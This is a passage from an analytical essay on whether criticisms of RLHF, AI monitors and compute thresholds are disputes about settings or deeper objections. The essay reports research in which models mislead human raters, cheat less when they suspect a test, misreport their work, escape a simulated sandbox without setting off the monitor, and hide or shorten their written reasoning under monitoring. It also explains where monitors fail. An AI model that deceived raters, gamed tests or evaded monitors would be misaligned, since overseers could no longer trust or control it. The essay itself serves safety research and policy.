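Another adjustment is to change who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a misconception will reward a model for repeating it. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to its training mix before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 came from users rating answers to their own prompts. Independent raters might share fewer of a user's mistakes, though they may still prefer a supportive tone.

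OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored an earlier version of the model, which it described as more balanced. That version came from the same general kind of training, so at least one setting of the method may be acceptable. The company also said it would add a test for sycophancy to its launch checks. A stricter critic could reply that "more balanced" is a low standard, and the 30–40% figure partly supports that reply.

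Some repairs replace RLHF. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a model trained without human ratings or correct answers. The model answers the same question many times, and with each answer it forecasts how the whole group will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the forecasts implied. Suppose a user insists on a falsehood, every forecast is that 25% of the answers will disagree with the user, and 40% do. Disagreeing then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while agreeing scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate forecasts.

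On a true/false test, this training cut the share of answers that the model reversed under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. It used considerably more computing power than the alternatives. The method uses no human feedback, so by Casper and colleagues' criterion it isn't RLHF. But its success doesn't show that RLHF could not have done as well, because developers can adopt a new method without showing that the old one can't be fixed.

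For factual questions, then, the dispute over sycophancy is mostly about thresholds. The right setting is less clear when someone asks for advice about a quarrel or a career, because there is no agreed answer to measure flattery against.

### Can people rate work that is beyond them?

The strongest category objection to RLHF is that its ratings can't be better than the judgment of the people who give them. If people overlook an error, the reward model learns that the error is acceptable, and more ratings from the same people will only reinforce this. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

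Raters can lack information or lack ability, and the difference matters when judging this objection. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged flat images of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be succeeding. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF can produce this kind of inflated performance when raters see only part of what happened. More raters looking at the same images would not have helped, but a second camera probably would have, and what raters can see is a parameter of the method.

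The best-known experiment on misleading answers mixed the two problems. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their wrong answers much more often:

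| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer than before on the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

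In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious problem they found by examining the code. The reward models scored answers about a story without seeing the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could learn little except how to sound correct. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human raters also work with limited information.

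Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward rising while accuracy fell. When they used the newer model with the cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return, so the missing text may not fully explain that pattern. They did not repeat the human ratings or test the other two set-ups.

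Wen and colleagues' results with human raters are still valid for the particular models they tested, and they show how badly training can go when the reward can't track the truth. But the missing story is a flaw in the settings, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that RLHF must mislead raters who have the relevant information.

A better test of that claim is to give raters the information and more help, and see whether their errors disappear. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate and could search the web.

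| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI with a search engine | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

The second row suggests that the error rate has a floor. Each sentence had between five and six ratings on average. If five people are each right 75.1% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 80.6%, presumably because people tended to go wrong on the same sentences, and adding raters doesn't correct mistakes they share.

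Help from the AI raised accuracy further, but only in some forms. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. Search results and quotations worked better because raters still had to make up their own minds. This advantage faded as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. The right amount of assistance therefore seems to change over time, so developers would have to keep adjusting it.

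In the most accurate arrangement, people rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%, so not everyone would still call it RLHF.

Assistance can also come from a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems, using weaker models in place of human judges. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers, which matters for training because approving a wrong answer reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

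These results are encouraging but limited. The judges were not people, the problems had answers that a program could check, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work on four kinds of oversight game, in which success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger. If human raters with good assistants eventually reach a limit too, it will be higher than the limit for unaided raters, but nobody knows whether it will be high enough for systems that outperform people at everything.

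The objection therefore holds against unaided raters when the work is too hard for them to judge and errors are serious, but it is unproven against raters with AI assistance. Developers could rely on assisted raters for some time and still need something else later.

### Do developers still use RLHF?

In 2023, a critic of RLHF could reasonably claim to be criticising the main way developers made language models behave. By 2026, developers were using several methods together. According to Elasky and colleagues, training on tasks such as creative writing and experimental design relies on ratings from human experts, language models or both. For code and mathematics, developers can often use a program to check the result. Shapira and colleagues give unit tests and proof checkers as examples.

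According to OpenAI's account of its training in 2025, the company shows a model examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning that combines many reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

Only the part of such a mixture in which people's preferences train a reward model is RLHF in the original sense. Unit tests involve no human ratings and no reward model that imitates them. Ratings by a language model feed the same kind of training, but many researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) because the feedback comes from a machine.

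Replacing human raters with programs weakens the objection about human ability in subjects where a program can check the work, but it doesn't remove the danger of a bad reward. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training rewarded the model only for code that passed the two easiest tests, which they chose because human raters tended to write tests of that kind. Strictly speaking, this was not RLHF, but the model still learned to write wrong code that looked right. A better set of tests might have prevented that, so developers who replace raters with automated checks will have threshold disputes about those checks.

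The original objection is as strong as before for work that no program can check. This work includes much of what people would want from a very capable system, such as policy advice or a plan for a research programme. Having an AI rate it avoids the limits of human judgement only if the AI is a better judge than people are, and somebody has to establish that first.

### Flaws that RLHF shares with its rivals

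Some of the problems with RLHF that Casper and colleagues call fundamental would remain under another method. One is that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. In the studies they cite, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63–77% of the time. Standard training treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. The RLHF trilemma partly formalizes this problem.

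Developers could train separate reward models for different groups, or let users choose among several styles. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can suit them all. But separate models won't settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot should help with something that affects other people. Casper and colleagues say in their appendix that this is a limitation of alignment in general. So although differences in people's values are a good objection to using one reward model for everyone, they are a poor reason to prefer a rival method that also has to choose whose values to follow.

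The same is true of failures in new situations. A model can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards if the right and wrong goals coincided during training. More varied examples reduce the risk, but no finite set removes it, whatever the source of the rewards.

Power-seeking is the least certain item on the list. Casper and colleagues suggest that a question-answering model might steer people away from difficult topics so that its answers score better. Their general argument is about optimal agents, and a trained language model may be far from optimal. If the argument applies, it applies equally to models rewarded for passing unit tests.

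The verdicts below take RLHF to be any method with the three steps in which people supply a substantial share of the ratings.

| Flaw | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Careless rating | Threshold dispute, unless the standard is zero mistakes |
| Expensive or crude feedback | Threshold dispute, unless no affordable version is good enough |
| One person's values don't fit a reward function | Unresolved: better models of people help, but nobody knows how closely they must fit |
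| Reward model generalises badly | Threshold dispute for most standards, category objection if the standard is perfection |
| Training exploits the reward model's errors | Threshold dispute if errors are light-tailed and independent of value; category objection to an unbounded reward with only a KL penalty if they are heavy-tailed |
| Sycophancy about facts | Threshold dispute |
| Sycophancy in personal advice | Unresolved, because the standard is unclear |
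| Raters can't judge the work, or models mislead them | Category objection to unaided raters on work beyond their ability; unresolved for raters with AI assistance |
| One reward model for a diverse society | Category objection to using a single reward model, but not to RLHF |
| Failure in new situations | Category objection under a standard of no failures, and equally one to other training methods |
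| Power-seeking | Not established, and not specific to RLHF |

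## Can a monitor be made good enough by moving its alarm threshold?

Developers use RLHF to make a model behave well and monitors to catch it when it doesn't. At any threshold for the suspicion score, a monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful actions that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do.

Lowering the threshold raises both the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and the share of harmless actions it flags. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Moving the threshold only moves the monitor along this curve. To catch more harm with the same number of false alarms, the monitor needs a signal that better separates harmful actions from harmless ones, which would shift the whole curve.

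### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and engineers have measured the company's monitor at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
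| High | 60% | 0.01% | 4 | 100 | 6% |

Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. At the high threshold, 94% of the alarms are still false. When the share of actions that are harmful, called the base rate, is this low, nearly every alarm is a mistake unless the monitor is extraordinarily good.

Suppose the staff can review 200 alarms a day and the company will accept at most one missed harmful action on an average day. The low threshold produces far too many alarms, the high one misses too many harmful actions, and the middle one has both problems. Thresholds in between don't work either, because any threshold that produces 200 alarms or fewer must be higher than the middle one, and every such threshold misses at least two harmful actions a day. If the staff set the threshold low and reviewed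 200 of the alarms at random, they would see only 2% of them and catch a harmful action about once every five days. Reviewing the 200 most suspicious alarms instead would have the same effect as raising the threshold.

Three measurements therefore show that no threshold would make this monitor good enough, as in the joint requirements test. The category objection holds against this monitor, given this staff, standard and base rate.

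### Ways out of the example

The same monitor would be fine in a smaller deployment. If the agents took only 1,000 actions a day and 10 were harmful, the low threshold would produce about 10 false alarms a day and miss an average of one harmful action every two days.

The company could also hire more reviewers. The three settings fit a simple model in which the scores of harmful and harmless actions form two bell curves with centres almost four standard deviations apart. The curves overlap about as much as those of the earlier classifier with s = 2. Under this model, catching 90% of harmful actions produces roughly 3,600 false alarms a day, 18 times what the current staff can review. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 300 hours of work a day. A bank might pay for that, but a small software company probably couldn't.

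A better signal would produce far fewer false alarms. If the centres were five standard deviations apart, the monitor could catch 90% of harmful actions with only about 100 false alarms a day.

A second monitor can have a similar effect. Suppose it examines only the alarms that the first one raises at its low threshold, and passes on 97% of the real ones and 1.5% of the false ones. The staff then receive about 160 alarms a day, and the two monitors together miss 0.8 harmful actions. This meets both requirements if the second monitor is that accurate on cases the first misclassified.

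Not every alarm needs a human response. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again adds little work. In their example, 10,000 retries would add only 1% to the day's work, though nobody would learn which alarms were real. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers before any human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. Automated monitoring also costs money. OpenAI reported using a significant amount of computing power when it extended monitoring to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools.

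Another weakness of human reviewers is that they get used to false alarms. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short post about tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026) describes an automatic grader that marked some of the model's runs as cheating. On a first skim, peralice took these for bugs in the grader and nearly dismissed them, because the model's own account of its work was so plausible. A closer look showed that the alarms were correct. The account was false, and the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported.

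### Is there a signal to detect?

All these remedies work only if the monitor scores harmful actions at least somewhat differently from harmless ones. If it doesn't, the curve becomes a straight diagonal, on which the detection rate always equals the false-alarm rate. No threshold would then be worth using, because to catch 90% of harmful actions, the company would have to flag 90% of all actions, or 900,000 a day.

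Much of the hope for a good signal rests on the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts or answers. Models that cheat on a task or follow an attacker's instructions have often written there that they were doing so. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples.

They give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in this way. The first is that a sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Almost all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result that emerges late in the stack can't go back to an earlier layer for more work unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. The second reason is that models tend to think aloud even about problems they could solve without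 writing anything.

Only the first reason offers much security, since a habit can change. But it has gaps too, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. A model could write out the innocent part of its reasoning and leave out the rest, or use words in a way people can't follow. The researchers call the chain of thought an incomplete representation of how a model reaches its decisions, and present monitoring it as an additional layer of safety.

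*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: the text omits the relevant information, the text contains it in a form that others can't easily understand, or the text states it clearly and the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A better monitor can fix the third and perhaps the second, but it can't fix the first, because the information isn't in the text. It is therefore worth finding out which failure has occurred before spending money on a better monitor or more threshold tuning.

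### How well did reading the reasoning work?

The most systematic early measurements are in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The company built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
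- In process tests, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In outcome tests, researchers can measure independently whether the model did something such as cheat, and the monitor has to predict it.

Intervention tests give the most direct evidence of whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. If a hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

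OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But monitors did badly on one test of whether they could spot reasoning about sycophancy, so a monitor can do well on average and still be poor at detecting a particular behavior.

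The researchers also asked a model about its behaviour afterwards, for example whether it had done "something sketchy". This helped the monitor, but mainly when it could read the reasoning behind the replies, which was more informative than the replies themselves. Developers can save such questions for cases that already look suspicious, so the questions could give the company in the example a fairly cheap second signal.

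*Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's paper on the evaluations, scores a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. Flagging everything scores 0, tossing a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1. In the example, the low threshold scores 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, the middle one 0.80, and the high one 0.60. The low threshold scores best even though it gives the staff 10,000 false alarms a day. The measure was designed to compare models, and it has the advantage of not depending on the base rate. But a developer can't infer from a score of 0.94 that a monitor will work in a company where one action in 100,000 is harmful.

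### The signal since 2025

Korbak and colleagues warned that a model's written reasoning is a fragile signal. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning readable. Rewarding reasoning for looking good may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing any of it down.

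The measurements were reassuring for a while. OpenAI's 2025 study followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability improved early on and otherwise changed little. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability was lower than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so the change can't be explained just by Astra writing less. According to the passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved, which is a kind of failure that a better monitor can't repair.

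Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. If so, this is an example of the architectural change that worried Korbak and colleagues. The site also reports that controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model with high controllability won't necessarily mislead anyone, but monitoring can no longer depend on the model being unable to do so.

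In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated the causes using two indirect measures, controllability and the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architectural changes improved it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Since the causes include things developers do to improve models, the problem does not appear to be specific to one model.

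In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported similar results from outside the companies in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI had been tracking the properties that make models monitorable while testing models before release. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) had already argued, drawing on 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened.

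凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the December report, gives details of three experiments.

The first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. This matters because the strongest argument for reading a model's reasoning is that hard tasks force the model to write it down, and a task now has to be harder to have that effect. If planning a harmful act were like solving a mathematics problem, a plan that would take a student 20 minutes would have had to appear in the earlier models' text but not in Astra's. Nobody has established that the two are alike, and a long plan carried out over days may still need a great deal of writing.

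In the second experiment, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result shows what they can do, and the report has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

The third tested a monitor that saw only actions. Researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, known only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

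The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. An attempt could fail because the monitor detected it or because the model lacked the skill to escape, so part of the increase may reflect more capable models rather than a weaker monitor. Where escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor caught nearly every case.

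That last result is the best evidence that a useful signal remains. AISI thinks monitoring still works when misbehaviour is difficult to hide or takes long reasoning. The evidence therefore supports a category objection to relying on written reasoning alone to catch harmful acts that a model can plan without writing. It doesn't yet support that objection for longer and more complicated acts, where the dispute is about how good the monitor is and how quickly models are becoming able to evade it.

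### Models that suspect a test

A monitor's curve comes from tests, usually ones in which researchers give a model a chance to misbehave. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the curve may be wrong.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Both suspicions were correct, and noticing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way.

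peralice tested Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The post reports a couple of days' work with one changed sentence, and peralice calls it very tentative. The results suggest that a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

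An error of this size could make the company in the example fail its own standard, even if its engineers had measured the monitor's curve correctly. Suppose the company estimated from tests that there would be 10 harmful actions a day, and the true number was higher by the same factor, 34 to 7. There would be nearly 50 harmful actions a day, and even the low threshold would miss more than two of them.

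Agents' awareness of a monitor can also weaken the signal it relies on. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that they were being monitored. A detection rate measured on agents that had not been told could therefore overstate how often the monitor would catch agents that know about it. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of evaluation limits what its alignment tests can establish.

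Some of OpenAI's evaluations check whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning on ordinary tasks, such as which theorem it used in a proof. The model has to reason through these tasks even when it is behaving well, so the tests work even if it never misbehaves under observation. OpenAI notes that it is still an open question how well they predict whether a monitor will detect real misbehaviour.

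### Can developers preserve the signal?

Defenders of monitoring reply that none of this decline is inevitable, because developers can measure monitorability and make training choices that protect it.

Monitorability has become easier to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an ordinary language model grade reasoning for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what matters). This takes little enough compute to do routinely. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for its score, so other developers can run the same tests.

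Training can help too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training models to be monitorable worked in a range of settings, including on models whose monitorability had already declined. The text also became a more faithful account of the models' reasoning. This is the most encouraging result so far because it concerns the information in the text, not just the reader's skill. A critic would care most about whether the gains survive further training, a model that adapts to avoid detection, and improvements in unwritten reasoning, and the paper leaves those questions open.

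Another option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, such a model could nearly match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once and tested capability mainly on mathematics, science and programming, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

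Whether these replies defeat the category objection depends on what the design includes. OpenAI describes monitorability as a property of both the monitor and the agent it watches. If the proposal is only to attach a monitor to whatever model a company builds, it takes the model's training as given, and no threshold will restore information that the model no longer writes down. If the proposal also covers how the company builds the model, then architecture, training rewards and model size are all settings that can be adjusted, and the dispute is largely about how much capability a developer should give up.

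Korbak and colleagues favour the broader proposal. They advise developers to publish monitorability scores and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training, for example, or decide against a new architecture. But they think a developer could reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

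AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Developers may still be able to reverse it deliberately, but a developer that gives up a faster or more capable model to do so will have to compete with others that have not.

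## Is a compute threshold set at the wrong number, or does it measure the wrong thing?

A law can bind competing developers equally, so that none of them falls behind by being careful. Legislators first have to decide which developers to bind, and both the European Union and California do so by counting the operations used to train a model.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the Act's text as of July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

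The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

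California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a step back from an earlier, vetoed bill by the same senator that would have regulated developers' operations more directly.

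| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
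| Can a developer above the line contest its status? | Yes, with evidence about capabilities | No |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes, by a Commission decision | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |

A model whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore faces extra duties in the EU and none under SB 53.

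### Why lawmakers count operations

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how many operations the training will use, because it has to set aside the chips. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then somebody may have misused or stolen it.

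Which duties make sense depends on when a developer learns that they apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can hardly follow rules about handling training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

Counting operations also keeps the number of regulated developers small. Belfield wrote that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the cost of compliance would be a small fraction of what they were already spending. Belfield assumed that computing power would continue to drive progress, and acknowledged that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms drove it instead.

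Computation is also easier to observe than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that large training runs need physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. But regulators have mostly relied on developers to report how much computation they used. Cloud companies' billing records could help check those reports. Classifiers have also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against a developer trying to disguise a training run.

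### Is the number wrong?

Much of the argument in Europe has been about the number. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Both proposals would still count operations, so this is a threshold dispute.

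A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. Ansari reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would offset less than two years of growth. According to Belfield, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Three years of growth at the same rate would bring the largest runs to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 100 times the 10²⁵ threshold.

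Whether this makes 10²⁵ too low depends on what the threshold is for, and people who agree on all the facts could still want to move it in opposite directions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to single out the most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold as models grow. If the aim is instead to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a larger model appears.

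Critics are right that a fixed number goes stale if nobody can change it. The Institute for Law & AI complains that the final draft of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. If the design includes a way to update the number, the dispute is about whether updates come quickly enough, which the pace test examines.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation and doesn't reopen the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes press reporting on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. But the text still had 10²⁵ in July.

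California's procedure is probably slower. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators replaced this power with a yearly report, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that the Legislature must adopt any change. The report's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If a change took a year to prepare and another year to pass, the largest training runs would grow sixteenfold in the meantime.

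Caution about updating a compute threshold quickly is understandable, because companies want to know what rules they will face and legislators worry that an agency will extend a law far beyond its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI suggests reviews at predictable intervals and a clause that limits which models future updates can cover. Both would make quick updates easier to accept.

Another objection, that any line is arbitrary, is too broad. It applies equally to speed limits and to any line that replaced the compute threshold. It would also rule out the extra scrutiny that American regulators give to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, an example from Bommasani and colleagues.

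A more serious complaint is that nobody has shown why the threshold should be anywhere near its current value. Ball and Ramakrishnan write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, that no research has found models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Better evidence about which models are dangerous could answer this complaint if danger correlates closely enough with training compute.

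### Two models that no number can separate

Suppose one developer trains model A with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it turns out to be harmless. Another trains model B with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and has it reason at great length about every task. Model B turns out to be dangerous.

| Cut-off | Covers harmless model A? | Covers dangerous model B? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, as in California | No | No |
| 10²⁵, as in the EU | Yes | No |
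| 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |

No other number does better. A cut-off that covers B must be below 8 × 10²⁴, which is also below 3 × 10²⁵, so it covers A too. Updating the number doesn't help, because it would have to be raised to spare A and lowered to cover B. If the law has to cover B and spare A, the category objection to using training compute as the measure of danger is sound.

B can be dangerous despite its modest training because the count leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, credits an early version of this objection to Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute thresholds ignored improvements made at inference. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it runs longer before answering. Other leading developers soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller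 o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. These figures are not measurements, but a model of the second kind would be far below both California's threshold and the EU's.

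Counting inference as well as training would make the threshold a new proposal by the redesign test, because it would give up the early warning that made training compute attractive. If the law counted all inference, the total would depend on a model's popularity, and a harmless chatbot with millions of users could easily have a higher total than a dangerous agent that runs only occasionally. If it counted operations per task instead, a developer couldn't know before training whether the law would apply, because customers often choose how much computation a model does on each task.

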